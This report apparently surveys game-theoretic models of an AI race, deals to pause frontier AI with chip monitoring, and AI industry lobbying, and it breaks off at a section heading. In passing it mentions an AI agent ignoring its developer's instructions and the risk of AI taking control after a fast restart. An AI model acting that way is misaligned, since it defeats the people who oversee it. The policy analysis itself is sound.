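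Investment in safety can leave states worse off. If better safety methods halve both probabilities of catastrophe, the thresholds double, as they do when the prize doubles. At *L* = 600, two states that were already racing gain, since each now expects −10 instead of −70. But two states that had been holding back now face a prisoner's dilemma, and if they start racing, each expects −10 instead of 50.

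Gan finds a similar effect among companies. When every company raises the share of its computing power spent on safety from 5% to 25%, the share spent on capability research also rises, from 50% to 75%. The probability of catastrophe falls from 75% to 53.6%, but it would have fallen further if the companies had not sped up. Gan therefore expects the White House Accord on Super Intelligence to slow development very little. In that agreement, made in September 2026, six AI and chip companies accepted safety controls and audits but no limit on speed. Gan's model probably exaggerates the speedup, because its companies gain nothing from serving customers and so have no reason to keep computing power for them.

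### The original race model

Most later models build on the one in *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013). In this model, several teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability drawn at random between 0 and μ, and chooses a safety level between 0 and 1. A team's score is its capability minus its safety level, and the team with the highest score wins. The winner's safety level is its chance of avoiding disaster, so a team that wins with a safety level of 0.7 has a 30% chance of causing one.

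A successful winner gets 1, and a disaster leaves every team with 0. A team that loses to a successful rival gets 1 − *e*, where *e* is the enmity between the teams. At *e* = 1, a team considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster. If none of the *n* teams knows how capable anyone is, including itself, the probability of disaster is

$$1-\frac{\mu}{en}$$

or zero if μ is at least *en*. With two teams, full enmity and μ = 1, the probability is 50%. Five such teams raise it to 80%, while halving the enmity between the original two reduces it to zero. A higher μ makes the race safer because skill then counts for more, so a team gains less by skimping on precautions.

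The race becomes more dangerous when teams know more about capabilities. With two teams, full enmity and μ = 2, the risk is zero if no team knows any team's capability, including its own. It rises to 33% if each team knows only its own capability and 42% if both teams know both. A team has more reason to cut corners on safety if it knows it is weak, or if it is leading and sees a rival close behind.

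The older result seems to count against inspections, but *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) reaches almost the opposite conclusion. In its model, two firms can change speed at any time and respond to what they see each other doing. If a firm can hide its progress for a while, it can build a bigger lead before its rival reacts, so restraint is harder to sustain. In the older model, each team chooses its safety level once and cannot respond to a rival that breaks its word. States can respond, so the newer result is the better guide to an agreement with inspections. The older result is still a reason for caution about intelligence gathered without an agreement, which may reveal only how close the rival is.

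Armstrong and colleagues assume that, at full enmity, a disaster is exactly as bad as losing to a rival. Their model therefore leaves out states that badly want to win but fear a disaster even more than losing.

### When a moratorium serves a state's own interest

*Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) models two states that can either race to superintelligence or pause to make it as safe as possible. A state gets 1 if it wins safely and 1 − *W* if its rival does, where *W* is the winner's advantage. If the winner loses control of its AI, both states get −*C*, which can be worse than defeat even for a state that badly wants to win. The other variables are Δ, one state's lead over the other, and σ, a measure of technological uncertainty.

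A state that pauses has a safety level of *s* = 1, so it runs no risk of catastrophe if it wins. A state that races has *s* = 0.85, which means a 15% risk. Racing also improves its odds against a pausing rival by a factor of *e*^*B*, where *B* = (1 − *s*)/σ and *e* is the mathematical constant 2.718. Let *P* be the rival's chance of winning when both states make the same choice. A state then prefers to pause alongside a pausing rival if

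$$C \ge \frac{W}{1-s}\left(1-e^{-B}\right)P-1$$

It prefers to pause even against a racing rival if

$$C \ge \frac{sW}{1-s}\left(e^{B}-1\right)P-1$$

Two equal states each have *P* = 0.5. If the winner takes everything (*W* = 1) and σ is 0.1, the thresholds are about 1.6 and 8.9. These separate three of the four "strategic worlds" that Roussel and colleagues describe. The fourth, Subversion, can arise only if one state is ahead. The table assumes a leader with an 88% chance of winning if both states make the same choice.

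| World | Stable outcome | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Preemption | Both race | Equal states, *C* below 1.6 |
| Trust | Both pause or both race | Equal states, *C* between 1.6 and 8.9 |
| Safe Harmony | Both pause | Equal states, *C* above 8.9 |
| Subversion | Leader pauses, follower races | One state well ahead, *C* between 1.4 and 3.6 |

In Subversion, the leader is likely to win anyway and would rather avoid the danger. The follower has only a 12% chance of winning if it pauses too, but racing raises that to 38%. If the United States is as far ahead as its spending suggests, Subversion may be a more realistic worry than a race between equals. An agreement would then have to offer the follower something other than safety.

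A smaller winner's advantage makes restraint easier. With *W* = 0.7, the thresholds for equal states fall to about 0.8 and 5.9. Doubling σ to 0.2 while keeping *W* at 1 lowers them to about 0.8 and 2.2. σ measures how much the result depends on luck, because one of the two states always wins in the formulas. Roussel and colleagues describe it as uncertainty about whether superintelligence is possible at all, but the model would have to represent that uncertainty separately.

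The 15% risk is a judgement based on surveys. In the largest, between 38% and 51% of more than 2,700 AI researchers gave at least a 10% chance to outcomes as bad as human extinction. In an earlier survey, the estimated chance of a bad or extremely bad outcome was 31%. But these estimates are about the future in general, whereas the model requires the extra risk from racing instead of pausing. With a risk of 5%, the thresholds for equal states become about 2.9 and 5.2. They don't triple when the risk falls to a third, because in this model a state that takes less risk also gains less speed.

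Roussel and colleagues also assume that states that pause eventually get superintelligence without the danger. A ban with no end date would be less attractive. Suppose mutual restraint in the worked example gives each state 0 instead of 50. A state then gains by racing alone whenever *L* is below 667. If *L* is below 250, both states would rather race together than stop together, so neither would want a treaty even if both were certain to keep it. Game theorists call this a deadlock. A moratorium with a credible way to end it is therefore easier to agree on than a permanent ban.

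Roussel and colleagues do not estimate *C*. They argue that governments' perception of it is rising, and cite expert warnings, opinion polls, the Bletchley summit and the creation of AI safety institutes. Most of this evidence is from 2023 and 2024. Since then, the summits have focused more on economic growth, and the American government has opposed global limits, though it has also agreed to discuss AI risks with China. The paper's argument that self-interest could lead states to a moratorium is logically sound, but the evidence that governments are getting closer to one is mixed.

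### Where other models draw the line

Abraham, Kavner and Moon (2025), in *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*, put the condition most simply. Let *A* be the payoff from developing artificial general intelligence first, *B* the payoff from coming second, and *x* the chance that a careful country still beats one that speeds up. If *c* is the expected cost of the danger, the race is a prisoner's dilemma when

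$$(0.5-x)(A-B)>c$$

and a trust game when *c* is larger. If *A* is 100, *B* is 20 and *x* is 0.2, the dividing line is *c* = 24. In this model the danger is the same whether one country speeds up or both do. A country whose rival is racing therefore has nothing to lose by joining in, and no catastrophe is bad enough to make it hold back alone.

Abraham and colleagues then add the income that countries earn from AI before anyone develops artificial general intelligence, which matters when investment is heavy. In the example, suppose *c* is 30, so the danger narrowly outweighs the temptation to race. If the chance that someone develops artificial general intelligence is 50% each year, mutual restraint holds as long as a state racing alone would earn less than 6 extra a year. If the chance is 10%, the limit is about 0.7, because the extra income would probably last for many years. Large commercial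 returns can thus undermine restraint even between states that agree on the danger.

A long race also gives states more chances to punish cheating. Suppose two countries agree that if either speeds up, both will race from then on. When artificial general intelligence is likely to be far off, the threat of losing the benefits of cooperation can deter both from speeding up, even if a single round would be a prisoner's dilemma. The threat works only if each country can detect the other's cheating.

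*The AI Race is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma*, a 2026 post on the forum LessWrong, reaches its title's conclusion from a similar model in which nothing happens if neither side builds superintelligence. Racing alone stops being worthwhile when the chance of catastrophe exceeds

$$\frac{\text{value of winning}}{\text{value of winning}+\text{cost of catastrophe}}$$

A 10% chance of catastrophe is enough to deter a state from racing if its leaders think catastrophe is nine times as bad as winning is good, and a 1% chance is enough if they think it is 99 times as bad. A post making this argument replies to Hunter Ash, who argued that deterrence would not work for superintelligence unless the chance of doom was "well north of 50%". His claim is true only if leaders think a catastrophe is no worse than winning is good.

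*Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) treats the race as a prisoner's dilemma because states care more about relative power than about absolute safety. In its account, falling behind a rival is an immediate danger, while losing control of AI is a future one. This plausibly describes how governments think, but it assumes the point in dispute, since the race would be a trust game if governments feared losing control enough.

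In most of the models, greater danger favours restraint. Fudenberg and Koh find the same three ranges as the worked example: only racing is stable when the risk is low, only restraint is stable when it is high, and both are stable in between. *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* (Root, 2026) also finds that catastrophic risks that build up over time could make cooperation possible. The main disagreement is about how large the danger is compared with the advantage of winning.

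### Who is racing, and for what

All these models treat each player as a single decision-maker, which governments are not. Roussel and colleagues point out that an American president's party must also win elections every four years, which can favour short-term gains. Suppose leaders count only half of *L* because they expect to be out of office before any catastrophe. In the worked example, they would race until the true value of *L* reached 667 if their rival showed restraint, or 2,000 if their rival raced.

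Companies count even less of the damage, since shareholders cannot lose more than they invested. Gan applies this to three companies that compete for a commercial prize and share the danger. In the model, the probability of catastrophe is 75% if they race, 12% if speed does not affect who wins the prize, and 6% under a common speed limit. The exact figures matter little, because Gan takes the 75% from a scenario and sets the strength of the competition so that the companies race at an assumed speed. But the model illustrates how a country's companies could be in a prisoner's dilemma with each other even if its government is in a trust game with another government. A government in that position would gain by restraining its own companies, provided it trusted the other government to do the same.

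It is also uncertain whether winning would be decisive. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) cites the political scientist James Fearon, who argues that countermeasures could protect a country's nuclear weapons even against a superintelligent attacker. Others think spies would soon steal whatever the winner had built. Either countermeasures or theft would reduce the gap between coming first and second. Ash replies that there is no time for a countermeasure, because once one side secretly builds a superintelligence it can control and switches it on, the other can no longer build its own in response. The disagreement is over whether the winner could turn a lead into lasting power faster than the other side could copy or resist it.

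Racing could also lead to war. A country that feared its rival was about to gain a decisive advantage might attack first. Rendall and colleagues add that a race would raise the chance of war over Taiwan, because of its chip factories. Adding the risk of war to the models would make racing less attractive, because a lone racer might be attacked before it gained the advantage. Rendall and colleagues also think China does not yet seem set on racing to superintelligence. If they are right, an American sprint could lead China to start racing too.

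Governments act on the risk they perceive, which may differ from the real risk. If *L* is really 1,200 but both governments believe it is 200, they will race. One sceptical government is enough to make both race. If China believes *L* is 600 and the United States believes it is 200, the United States will race whatever China does, and China will then do better by racing too. Rendall and colleagues expect policymakers to dismiss superintelligence as science fiction until they have concrete evidence of it.

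Better evidence of danger, such as an alarming incident, might not lead states to hold back, because it is often also evidence of power. *The AI Race is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma* quotes Leopold Aschenbrenner, who wrote in 2024 that governments worried enough to take safety seriously would also realise that economic and military dominance was at stake. In the worked example, if the prize and the harm from a catastrophe both double, states' incentives stay the same. A commenter on the post added that leaders might have a personal stake, because superintelligence built soon enough might save them from dying of old age. But some evidence makes AI look more dangerous without making it more useful to the state that owns it, such as an agent ignoring its developer's instructions.

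### What would show which game it is

The gap between first and second place is probably the easiest to study. Researchers can measure how many months followers take to match a leading model, and whether the leader keeps its customers or gains a military advantage in that time. Company accounts show how much more companies earn by moving faster. These measurements would not establish what superintelligence would do, but if followers kept catching up quickly and leaders gained little from being early, the case that states face a prisoner's dilemma would be weaker.

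States could also test how far ahead a cheat could get before anyone noticed. Aarne and Petrie show why this matters with a model of two states that have already agreed to limits. They set the value of keeping the agreement at 1. If *U* is the value of winning the race, *d* the probability that a race ends in catastrophe, and *w* the chance that the first state to cheat goes on to win, the agreement is stable when

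$$U(1-d)w<1$$

With *U* = 1.5 and *d* = 0.1, a state gains by cheating only if its chance of winning, *w*, is above 74%. If *U* is 2, the threshold falls to 56%. Governments could estimate *w* by running exercises in which one team hides a training run and another looks for it. Aarne and Petrie's figures are somewhat optimistic, because they treat defeat by a rival as equal to a catastrophe. States would probably prefer defeat to catastrophe, so the prospect of losing the race would deter them less than the figures imply.

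The danger is harder to measure. The models require estimates of how much risk one racing state creates and how much a second adds. If the second adds nothing, a state will never hold back while its rival races. Comparing accidents at companies that move at different speeds might help, but the catastrophes that matter most have not happened, and small accidents may be a poor guide to them.

Leaders' beliefs are the hardest to observe, since leaders have reasons to exaggerate or hide them. An action that requires a sacrifice, such as delaying a valuable model, is better evidence than a speech. The most informative step would be for one government to offer the other a specific limit on training, with inspections that both could trust. A state in either a prisoner's dilemma or a trust game should accept, because in both it prefers mutual restraint to mutual racing. A state that refused would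 probably either doubt the inspections or prefer the race.

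## Whether a deal gets harder as computing power grows

Two governments that want to keep an agreement in its first month might find it much harder to keep two years later, because their companies may go on installing chips. *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) models how quickly this could happen during a pause in frontier AI.

### A leader, a follower and a frozen frontier

In Gan's model, one country leads and the other is six months behind. At full speed, as in Gan's model of racing companies, the leader would take 18 months to get from AI that automates programming (a capability of 0) to AI that outperforms the best human scientists (a capability of 1). Instead, the two countries agree to stop improving their AI when the leader is at 0, but continue safety research.

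They do not stop installing chips. Total compute after *t* months is

$$K(t)=K_0e^{gt},\qquad g=\frac{\ln 2}{6}$$

where *K*₀ is the compute at the start. This value of *g* makes compute double every six months, so after 24 months it has doubled four times and is 16 times larger. Research speeds up by less. Gan assumes that research capacity, which sets how fast a country can advance from a given level of capability, rises with the square root of compute. Sixteen times the compute therefore gives √16 = 4 times the research capacity.

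A follower that breaks the agreement makes progress through its own research and by picking up knowledge from the leader, which Gan calls diffusion:

$$\text{follower's speed}=\text{own research}+0.106\times\text{gap}$$

Diffusion closes 10.6% of the remaining gap each month. It supplies 81% of the follower's progress at first but contributes less as the gap narrows, because there is less left to learn from the leader. A follower six months behind therefore needs 12 months to catch up with a leader that has stopped advancing.

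The lead and the catch-up time are both judgements that Gan took from *How to pace the US frontier*, by the forecasting group AI Futures Project. The group put the American lead over China at about 4–8 months and thought China would take about a year to catch up if the United States halted. Gan then calculated how much diffusion would make the two figures consistent. In a simpler version of the calculation, the diffusion share is 94% for a four-month lead and 58% for an eight-month lead.

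During the pause, the gap between the two countries' models stays the same. But the later the follower starts a secret programme, the more compute it can use:

| Month in which cheating starts | Compute, relative to the start | Research capacity, relative to the start | Time to catch up |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 12 months |
| 6 | 2 | 1.4 | 10.25 months |
| 12 | 4 | 2 | 8.61 months |
| 18 | 8 | 2.8 | 7.10 months |
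| 24 | 16 | 4 | 5.74 months |

Catch-up time falls by only about half as research capacity quadruples, because diffusion in this model does not depend on compute. A follower that relied entirely on its own research would need 6 months to catch up at the start and 1.7 months after two years.

The response window is the catch-up time minus any time the leader needs to restart its own programme. The window begins when the cheating begins, so the leader must discover the secret programme and react before the window closes. Inspectors who take ten months to notice would be in time if the secret programme started on the first day, but too late if it started in month 12.

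### The cost of deterring a secret advance

Gan then asks whether the two countries would pay for enough monitoring. Each country receives a payoff of 1 for surviving and another 4 if it alone controls the technology. They expect to share control equally if both pause or both race. The chance of catastrophe is 10% if both pause, 20% if one races and 40% if both race. Racing lowers a country's payoff by 0.8, and pausing lowers it by 0.2.

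| | Calculation | Payoff |
|---|---|---|
| Both pause | 0.9 × 3 − 0.2 | 2.5 |
| Both race | 0.6 × 3 − 0.8 | 1.0 |
| Race while the other pauses | 0.8 × 5 − 0.8 | 3.2 |
| Pause while the other races | 0.8 × 1 − 0.2 | 0.6 |

Without monitoring, this is a prisoner's dilemma. Suppose that monitoring would on average detect cheating *m* times a month, and that the response window is *w* months. A cheat then escapes detection with probability *e*^(−*mw*). If the other country finds out in time, it restarts its own programme and both end up with 1.0. Cheating does not pay as long as

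$$e^{-mw}(3.2-1.0)\le 2.5-1.0,\quad\text{so}\quad m\ge\frac{0.383}{w}$$

With a 12-month window, *m* must be at least 0.032. At that value, inspectors have only a 32% chance of catching a cheat in time, but this is enough to deter cheating because getting caught means losing so much.

Monitoring lowers each country's payoff by 27*m*. Each gains 1.5 from a mutual pause compared with a race, so neither will accept *m* above 1.5/27, or about 0.056. At that level, monitoring deters cheating only if the window is at least 0.383/0.056, or about 6.9 months. The follower's catch-up time falls to 6.9 months in month 18.9 of the pause. After that, enough monitoring to deter cheating lowers each country's payoff by more than the agreement raises it.

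| Change to the main example | Cooperation holds through month |
|---|---|
| None | 18.9 |
| Both countries do the same verified safety research | 25.5 |
| Monitoring costs half as much | 31.8 |
| Monitoring costs twice as much | never starts |
| The leader needs one month to restart | 14.8 |
| The leader needs two months to restart | 10.9 |

Gan's simulations suggest that matched safety research cuts the risk of catastrophe by about a third, which raises the payoff from a mutual pause to 2.6. The countries can then accept more monitoring and have less reason to cheat. The result for cheaper monitoring stops at month 31.8 because the 36-month pause would then end before a cheating country could catch up.

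### How much the dates depend on the scenario

These dates come from an illustrative scenario. Gan writes that there is no evidence on which to base the values for survival and control. The cost of monitoring is also an assumption. These assumptions affect the month 18.9 date much more than the finding that the window shrinks.

Governments may also want more than a 32% chance of catching a cheat. By Gan's formula, a 90% chance would require *m* to be 0.19 on the first day, about three and a half times the most either country would accept. In this example, no deal that both countries would sign could make detection nearly certain.

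A bigger problem is that cheating may not change who finishes first. Suppose the follower starts cheating at once and nobody notices for the full 36 months. It passes the frozen leader after a year, but the leader restarts on schedule with far more compute and still reaches capability 1 first, in month 39.6. The follower's temporary lead is therefore valuable only if it can use it before then, for example to disable the leader's computers.

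In other respects the main example favours the agreement. It assumes that the follower's own research runs at only 13% of the leader's speed, which is what 1.7% of the leader's compute would produce under Gan's square-root rule. According to Epoch AI's *AI chips*, about 72% of the world's AI compute since 2022 has ended up in the United States and about 10% in China, which gives China about 14% of the American total. Under the same rule, China's own research would run at 37% of American speed. When Gan tested followers at 27% and 42% while keeping the six-month lag, cooperation ended in month 8.0 and month 2.5 respectively. National totals do not show how much compute either country could put into one programme, but a Chinese breakout could well be faster than the main example implies.

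A follower six months behind the leader but with equal compute would catch up in 4.4 months. At Gan's main monitoring cost, an agreement with such a follower could not start. At half that cost, it could start, because a window of 3.45 months would be enough.

### How investors might respond

Gan takes the growth of compute as given but acknowledges that an agreement could change it. If companies build data centres mainly to train better models, a long pause would reduce the return on those data centres. Investors might then cut their spending, which would make the response window shrink more slowly.

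How much companies cut back would depend on what they could still do with the chips. One of AI Futures Project's proposals would require companies to use at least 70% of their compute to serve customers and 25% for safety research. As long as demand for its existing models kept growing, a company under that rule could still earn more by buying more chips, so it might add them almost as fast as before.

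Companies might also build to be ready for the end of the pause. *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (Finke, 2026) warns that if an agreement has a fixed end date, developers who are confident that states will not renew it could spend the pause preparing to expand. States might then have to limit those preparations too, which would make the agreement harder to enforce. The approaching date would also give companies an obvious moment to lobby against renewal.

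In Gan's model, compute grows 64-fold over a 36-month pause, so research capacity grows eightfold. When the pause ends, the leader gets from capability level 0 to 1 in about 3.6 months instead of 18. Yet the chance of catastrophe is only 2.3% after such a pause, compared with 80% if both countries race from the start. Much of that improvement comes from safety research during the pause. But the model also adds no penalty for a fast restart, because it attaches part of the danger to each step in capability, however quickly developers take it, and the rest to time spent at each level.

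Others think unused chips are dangerous because they would allow a fast restart. AI Futures Project calls them "dry tinder" because they could set off very fast progress if an agreement collapsed. Forethought's *Plan A's problem with dry tinder* argues that the stockpile could cause an explosive acceleration that would not otherwise have happened, greatly raising the risk of AI taking control. Plan A, which would let chips accumulate during a slowdown, is meant to deter breaches by letting each side destroy the other's compute. Forethought doubts that the two sides could detect violations quickly and reliably enough for this to work.

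*Five counterintuitive insights from Plan A*, a post by a Plan A co-author, argues that adding compute is good while countries are coordinating, provided they prepare to control it if the deal breaks down. The post describes an open breakdown as a bigger and more neglected risk than a secret project. Gan's model covers only secret cheating, so it leaves out open breakdown, which may be the greater risk of continuing to build compute.

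An agreement could reduce the reward for stockpiling by loosening its limits gradually, because developers would then have no single date to build towards. Finke envisages raising the permitted training compute in steps and recommends that, after an initial fixed period, a new organisation set the conditions for relaxing the limits.

Finke would also let a state withdraw in extraordinary circumstances after four months' notice, which is roughly how long the fastest construction of a frontier data centre has taken. The notice period is meant to let members withdraw in time to stay ahead if a country outside the agreement starts building. But a member that already has a large stock of idle chips needs no construction time. If it gives notice, its rivals have only those four months to prepare for its restart, so their own chips must be ready too.

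### If spending levels off

Gan's six-month doubling means fourfold growth a year, which matches OpenAI's recent growth. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) estimates that OpenAI had the equivalent of about 100,000 Nvidia H100 chips at the end of 2023, 400,000 a year later and 1.7 million at the end of 2025. The world's stock of AI chips grew more slowly, tripling in 2025 to the equivalent of about 20 million H100s.

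OpenAI and Anthropic together used only about 15–20% of the compute in operation at the end of 2025, so their compute can grow faster than the industry's for a few years as they take a larger share. For an agreement between states, a country's total compute is probably a better guide than any one company's, because a government planning to cheat could use chips from several companies. Epoch AI finds that the computing power of new chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024.

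Growth may slow further, since the consensus forecast in Vanguard's figures has hyperscalers' spending nearly flat after 2027. Even flat spending would add chips, and Epoch AI notes that AI chips have become about 30% more cost-effective each year. This rough calculation starts from a world stock of 20 million H100 equivalents, two thirds of them added in 2025, and scales each year's additions by spending and cost-effectiveness. If no chips wear out and AI's share of the spending stays the same, the stock would grow about 2.6-fold in 2026 and 2.1-fold in 2027. By 2029 it would grow only about 1.5-fold a year, doubling roughly every 20 months.

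Gan's formula for two equally capable countries shows what slower growth would do. If a secret programme becomes decisive once it has made as much progress as the first 12 months of a full-speed race, cooperation lasts until month

$$d=\frac{1}{\gamma}\ln\frac{e^{12\gamma}-1}{e^{6.89\gamma}-1}$$

where γ is the monthly growth rate of research capacity, half that of compute.

| Compute doubles every | Compute after 24 months, relative to the start | Cooperation lasts until month |
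|---|---|---|
| 6 months | 16 | 12.4 |
| 9 months | 6.3 | 17.1 |
| 12 months | 4 | 21.9 |
| 20 months | 2.3 | 34.6 |

The last figure applies only to a pause long enough for a cheat to finish before the scheduled restart. In Gan's main example, which has a leader and a follower, faster growth has the opposite effect. If compute doubles every three months, cooperation ends in month 10.9 instead of month 18.9.

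Construction may also slow growth. Epoch AI's *Compute scaling will slow down due to increasing lead times* estimates that each tenfold increase in scale adds about a year to the time between deciding to build and having the compute. On that basis, a trillion-dollar cluster would arrive around 2035 rather than around 2030.

Slower growth in computing power could make an agreement less urgent as well as easier to keep. *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (2025) uses OpenAI's spending forecasts to estimate when AI will complete, with 50% reliability, tasks that take a person a month. Slower compute growth moves the estimate from 2029 to 2033. That forecast is a year old, and the low training compute of many Claude models in 2026 suggests that better algorithms can make up for some of the slowdown. A spending plateau is therefore weaker evidence that signatories have years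 to spare than that an agreement would last longer.

### What a cheat gains under different designs

The design of an agreement also affects how far ahead a party can get by cheating. Aarne and Petrie compare two kinds of agreement based on the security processors they propose for AI chips. In a verification-based agreement, the processors confirm what the chips have done but do not restrict what they can do. In a ruleset-based agreement, the chips block forbidden work, such as training above a compute threshold without passing safety checks. States can change those rules only if all or most of them approve the update with a cryptographic signature.

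Aarne and Petrie expect that the first state to cheat would gain less under the verification-based agreement than under a ruleset, because the other states can abandon the agreement's limits as soon as they detect the cheating. Under a ruleset, a state that has secretly learned to bypass the locks can run its chips freely while its rivals' chips remain restricted. It could also refuse to sign an update that would lift those restrictions.

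In the race model, where winning is worth 1.5 and there is a 10% chance of catastrophe, a state gains from cheating only if the first to cheat has more than a 74% chance of winning. States would therefore comply with a verification-based agreement if that chance were 55%, but not with a ruleset if bypassing it raised the chance to 80%. The 55% and 80% are only illustrative, because nobody has built either system.

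If an agreement relies on verification alone, every member's chips remain ready for forbidden work if it breaks down, and this danger grows with the stock of chips. Locking chips to a ruleset makes a sudden collapse less likely. States that make their own chips could still leave gradually by producing new ones without the locks, but the other members would have time to react.

Aarne and Petrie would prefer a ruleset if a short burst of cheating could be decisive. With nearly real-time checks, a cheater might have to succeed within hours, which they do not think is currently plausible. Gan's results support this view, since even a follower with equal compute that cheats two years into a pause needs 1.2 months to catch up. Verification-based agreements therefore look like the better choice for now, but only if inspectors report violations within days or weeks. If detection took six months,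 members could no longer count on responding in time.

### Signing sooner or later

The 18.9 months in Gan's results start when the pause does, so they are not a deadline for signing. If both countries keep racing at full speed, the follower's catch-up time never falls below 9.9 months, because the leader keeps advancing too. That is well above the 6.9 months needed in the main example. In this model, the response window shrinks less during a year of racing before a deal than during a year under one.

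Delay carries other risks. Gan attributes three quarters of the danger of a full-speed race to the second half of the capability scale, which the leader crosses in about three months. Governments that wait for unmistakable warning signs may have only weeks to negotiate. The AI Futures Project adds that governments may change their minds while waiting, or may not agree that AI has passed a milestone until it has passed a more dangerous one.

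Waiting also gives inspectors more chips to find. If they had failed to account for 1% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, they would have missed the equivalent of about 200,000 H100s. On the growth estimate above, 1% would be equivalent to about 1.1 million H100s by the end of 2027. About 32,000 H100s can complete a training run of 10^26 operations in three months.

The strongest argument for waiting is that verification could improve. In Gan's main example, halving the cost of monitoring adds nearly 13 months of cooperation, and when the two sides are nearly equal, it can determine whether an agreement starts at all. AI Futures Project wants developers to build tools such as network taps, which would let inspectors measure how companies use their chips, and equipment that restricts chips to running finished models. Without such preparation, two countries that tried to pause might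 each have to shut down most of their AI chips for a time. But developing these tools depends more on money and engineers than on waiting, and governments could fund the work before agreeing on any limit.

Clearer evidence of danger makes cooperation more valuable, so states should be willing to pay more for monitoring, but it can also weaken the threat that deters cheating. When Gan ran the game again with an 80% chance of catastrophe in a race, the leader would rather let the follower go ahead than restart its own programme, so the follower had little to fear from getting caught. The threat becomes credible only after 6.1 months of safety research, and cooperation then lasts until month 10.4. With a 28% chance of catastrophe, the threat works from the first day, but the agreement is worth so little that it lasts only until month 0.1.

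A wider lead also has mixed effects. Waiting for one could give Washington more time to respond but Beijing less reason to sign. The United States could widen its lead by better protecting its algorithms or limiting China's chips. In Gan's simulations, halving diffusion adds 2.9 months to the follower's catch-up time, and halving the growth of its research capacity adds 1.3 months. But a country further behind may expect less from a pause that preserves the existing balance. If the leader expects 55% of control instead of 50%, cooperation ends in month 10.8, and at 60% it ends in month 2.9. Gan calculates these effects separately, so the model cannot show which would be larger.

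Members of the AI Futures Project disagree about whether to slow AI aggressively now. Slowing now would set a precedent, but AI will be more useful for safety research during a later slowdown. They agree that governments should start with a moderate trial, because regulators learn to enforce limits through practice. The United States could run such a trial on its own companies, which would show how much monitoring costs, one of the most important inputs to Gan's model.

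## Whether money and economic dependence block regulation

Even a moderate trial of limits on American companies would need politicians willing to impose it. Investment could make them unwilling in four ways. Companies can spend money on lobbying and elections. Growth and share prices can come to depend on AI spending. Governments can compete for data centres by offering lighter rules. And governments may buy AI, fund its development or own part of the companies that make it.

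### Lobbying and elections

OpenAI, Anthropic and Nvidia together spent about $7.5 million on lobbying the US federal government between July and September 2026, 61% more than a year earlier, according to *Boom in Major AI Company Spending on Lobbyists* (2026) by POGO, a Washington watchdog group. *Meta tops Big Tech lobbying as AI labs talk antitrust* (Gold, 2026) reports that Meta alone spent $5.9 million in the same quarter. *Reeling From Major Lawsuit Losses, Big Tech Injects Huge Sums* (Issue One, 2026) put first-quarter spending by 11 technology companies and their trade associations at $20 million.

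These sums are tiny compared with the investment. Amazon, Microsoft, Meta and Alphabet together spend $7.5 million on capital expenditure about every five minutes. The companies could afford to lobby far more than they do, so a small total is poor evidence that they have little influence. The disclosures also don't show whether any lobbyist changed a vote.

Lobbying has also not risen in step with investment. digi.no's *KI-gigantene pøser ut penger på lobbyvirksomhet*, citing the Financial Times, reports that Anthropic nearly tripled its federal lobbying spending in the first half of 2026, to $3.53 million, and OpenAI nearly doubled its spending, to $2.22 million. Google and Microsoft, which invest far more, spent about the same as in previous years (roughly $6.5 million and $5 million). Anthropic and OpenAI are newer companies, and the prospect of regulation more likely explains their increases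 than investment does. POGO notes that members of the current Congress have introduced at least 99 bills on AI, about half of them aimed at reducing harms.

Much more money went into the November 2026 elections. Campaign Legal Center's *The AI Industry’s Influence Operation* (2026) counts over $180 million in donations from AI developers, executives and investors to super PACs (political committees that can raise and spend unlimited sums) and to groups that don't disclose their donors. Stan (2026) reports in *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* that the AI super PACs spent $79 million on 68 House and Senate seats.

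The money came from two networks that disagree about how strictly to regulate AI. Leading the Future wants light regulation and one national rulebook that overrides state laws. Its largest donors include the investors Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz, who gave $25 million each, and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman. Public First, which has significant backing from Anthropic, wants stronger safeguards. Brendan Steinhauser of the Alliance for Secure AI Action was therefore overstating his case when he told POGO that "all of the money is on the side of no regulation".

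Their biggest contest was a Democratic primary in New York in June. Leading the Future spent more than $8.1 million against Alex Bores, a co-author of New York's RAISE Act, and Public First spent about $15 million supporting him. Bores lost to Micah Lasher, who also supported AI rules and had campaigned on AI safety.

Leading the Future did no better in November. The most it spent on a competitive general election was $4.8 million to support Darline Graham, a Republican running for the Senate in South Carolina. She lost to an opponent who called her "Data Center Darline". Voters also rejected AI data centres in 40 of 41 ballot measures. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had said in October that AI money in politics was clearly not working.

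The election results are weak evidence about what the money can do, though. Democrats won both houses of Congress (Parekh, 2026, *AI: Pacing 2.0, and Who Writes the AI Rules in 2027*), and many of the Republicans would have lost anyway. The networks also avoided close races. *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (Sledge, 2026) describes super PACs changing tactics in response to a bipartisan backlash. According to figures from that analysis, summarised in *Leading the Future AI Super PAC* (Bot Mutiny, 2026), only 5% of the AI committees' direct spending had gone to contested general elections by late October.

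Backing safe candidates can still help an industry gain influence. In *How crypto and AI lost the midterms*, White (2026) illustrates the tactic with the cryptocurrency industry's main super PAC, which advertised a success rate of about 92%. It had won all 74 races where its candidate was the favourite, but only 10 of 18 competitive ones. Small gifts to likely winners reward loyalty, and a high success rate frightens other lawmakers. White thinks much of crypto's leverage came from that fear and that the losses have reduced it. Something similar may be true of the AI industry.

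A binding treaty would be more vulnerable to this kind of influence than an ordinary law. Two thirds of the US senators voting must approve a treaty, so if all 100 vote, 34 can block it. An industry that can't decide the next congressional elections might still keep the support of 34 senators. Presidents can make some international agreements without a Senate vote, but a successor can usually abandon those more easily.

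### How much growth depends on AI

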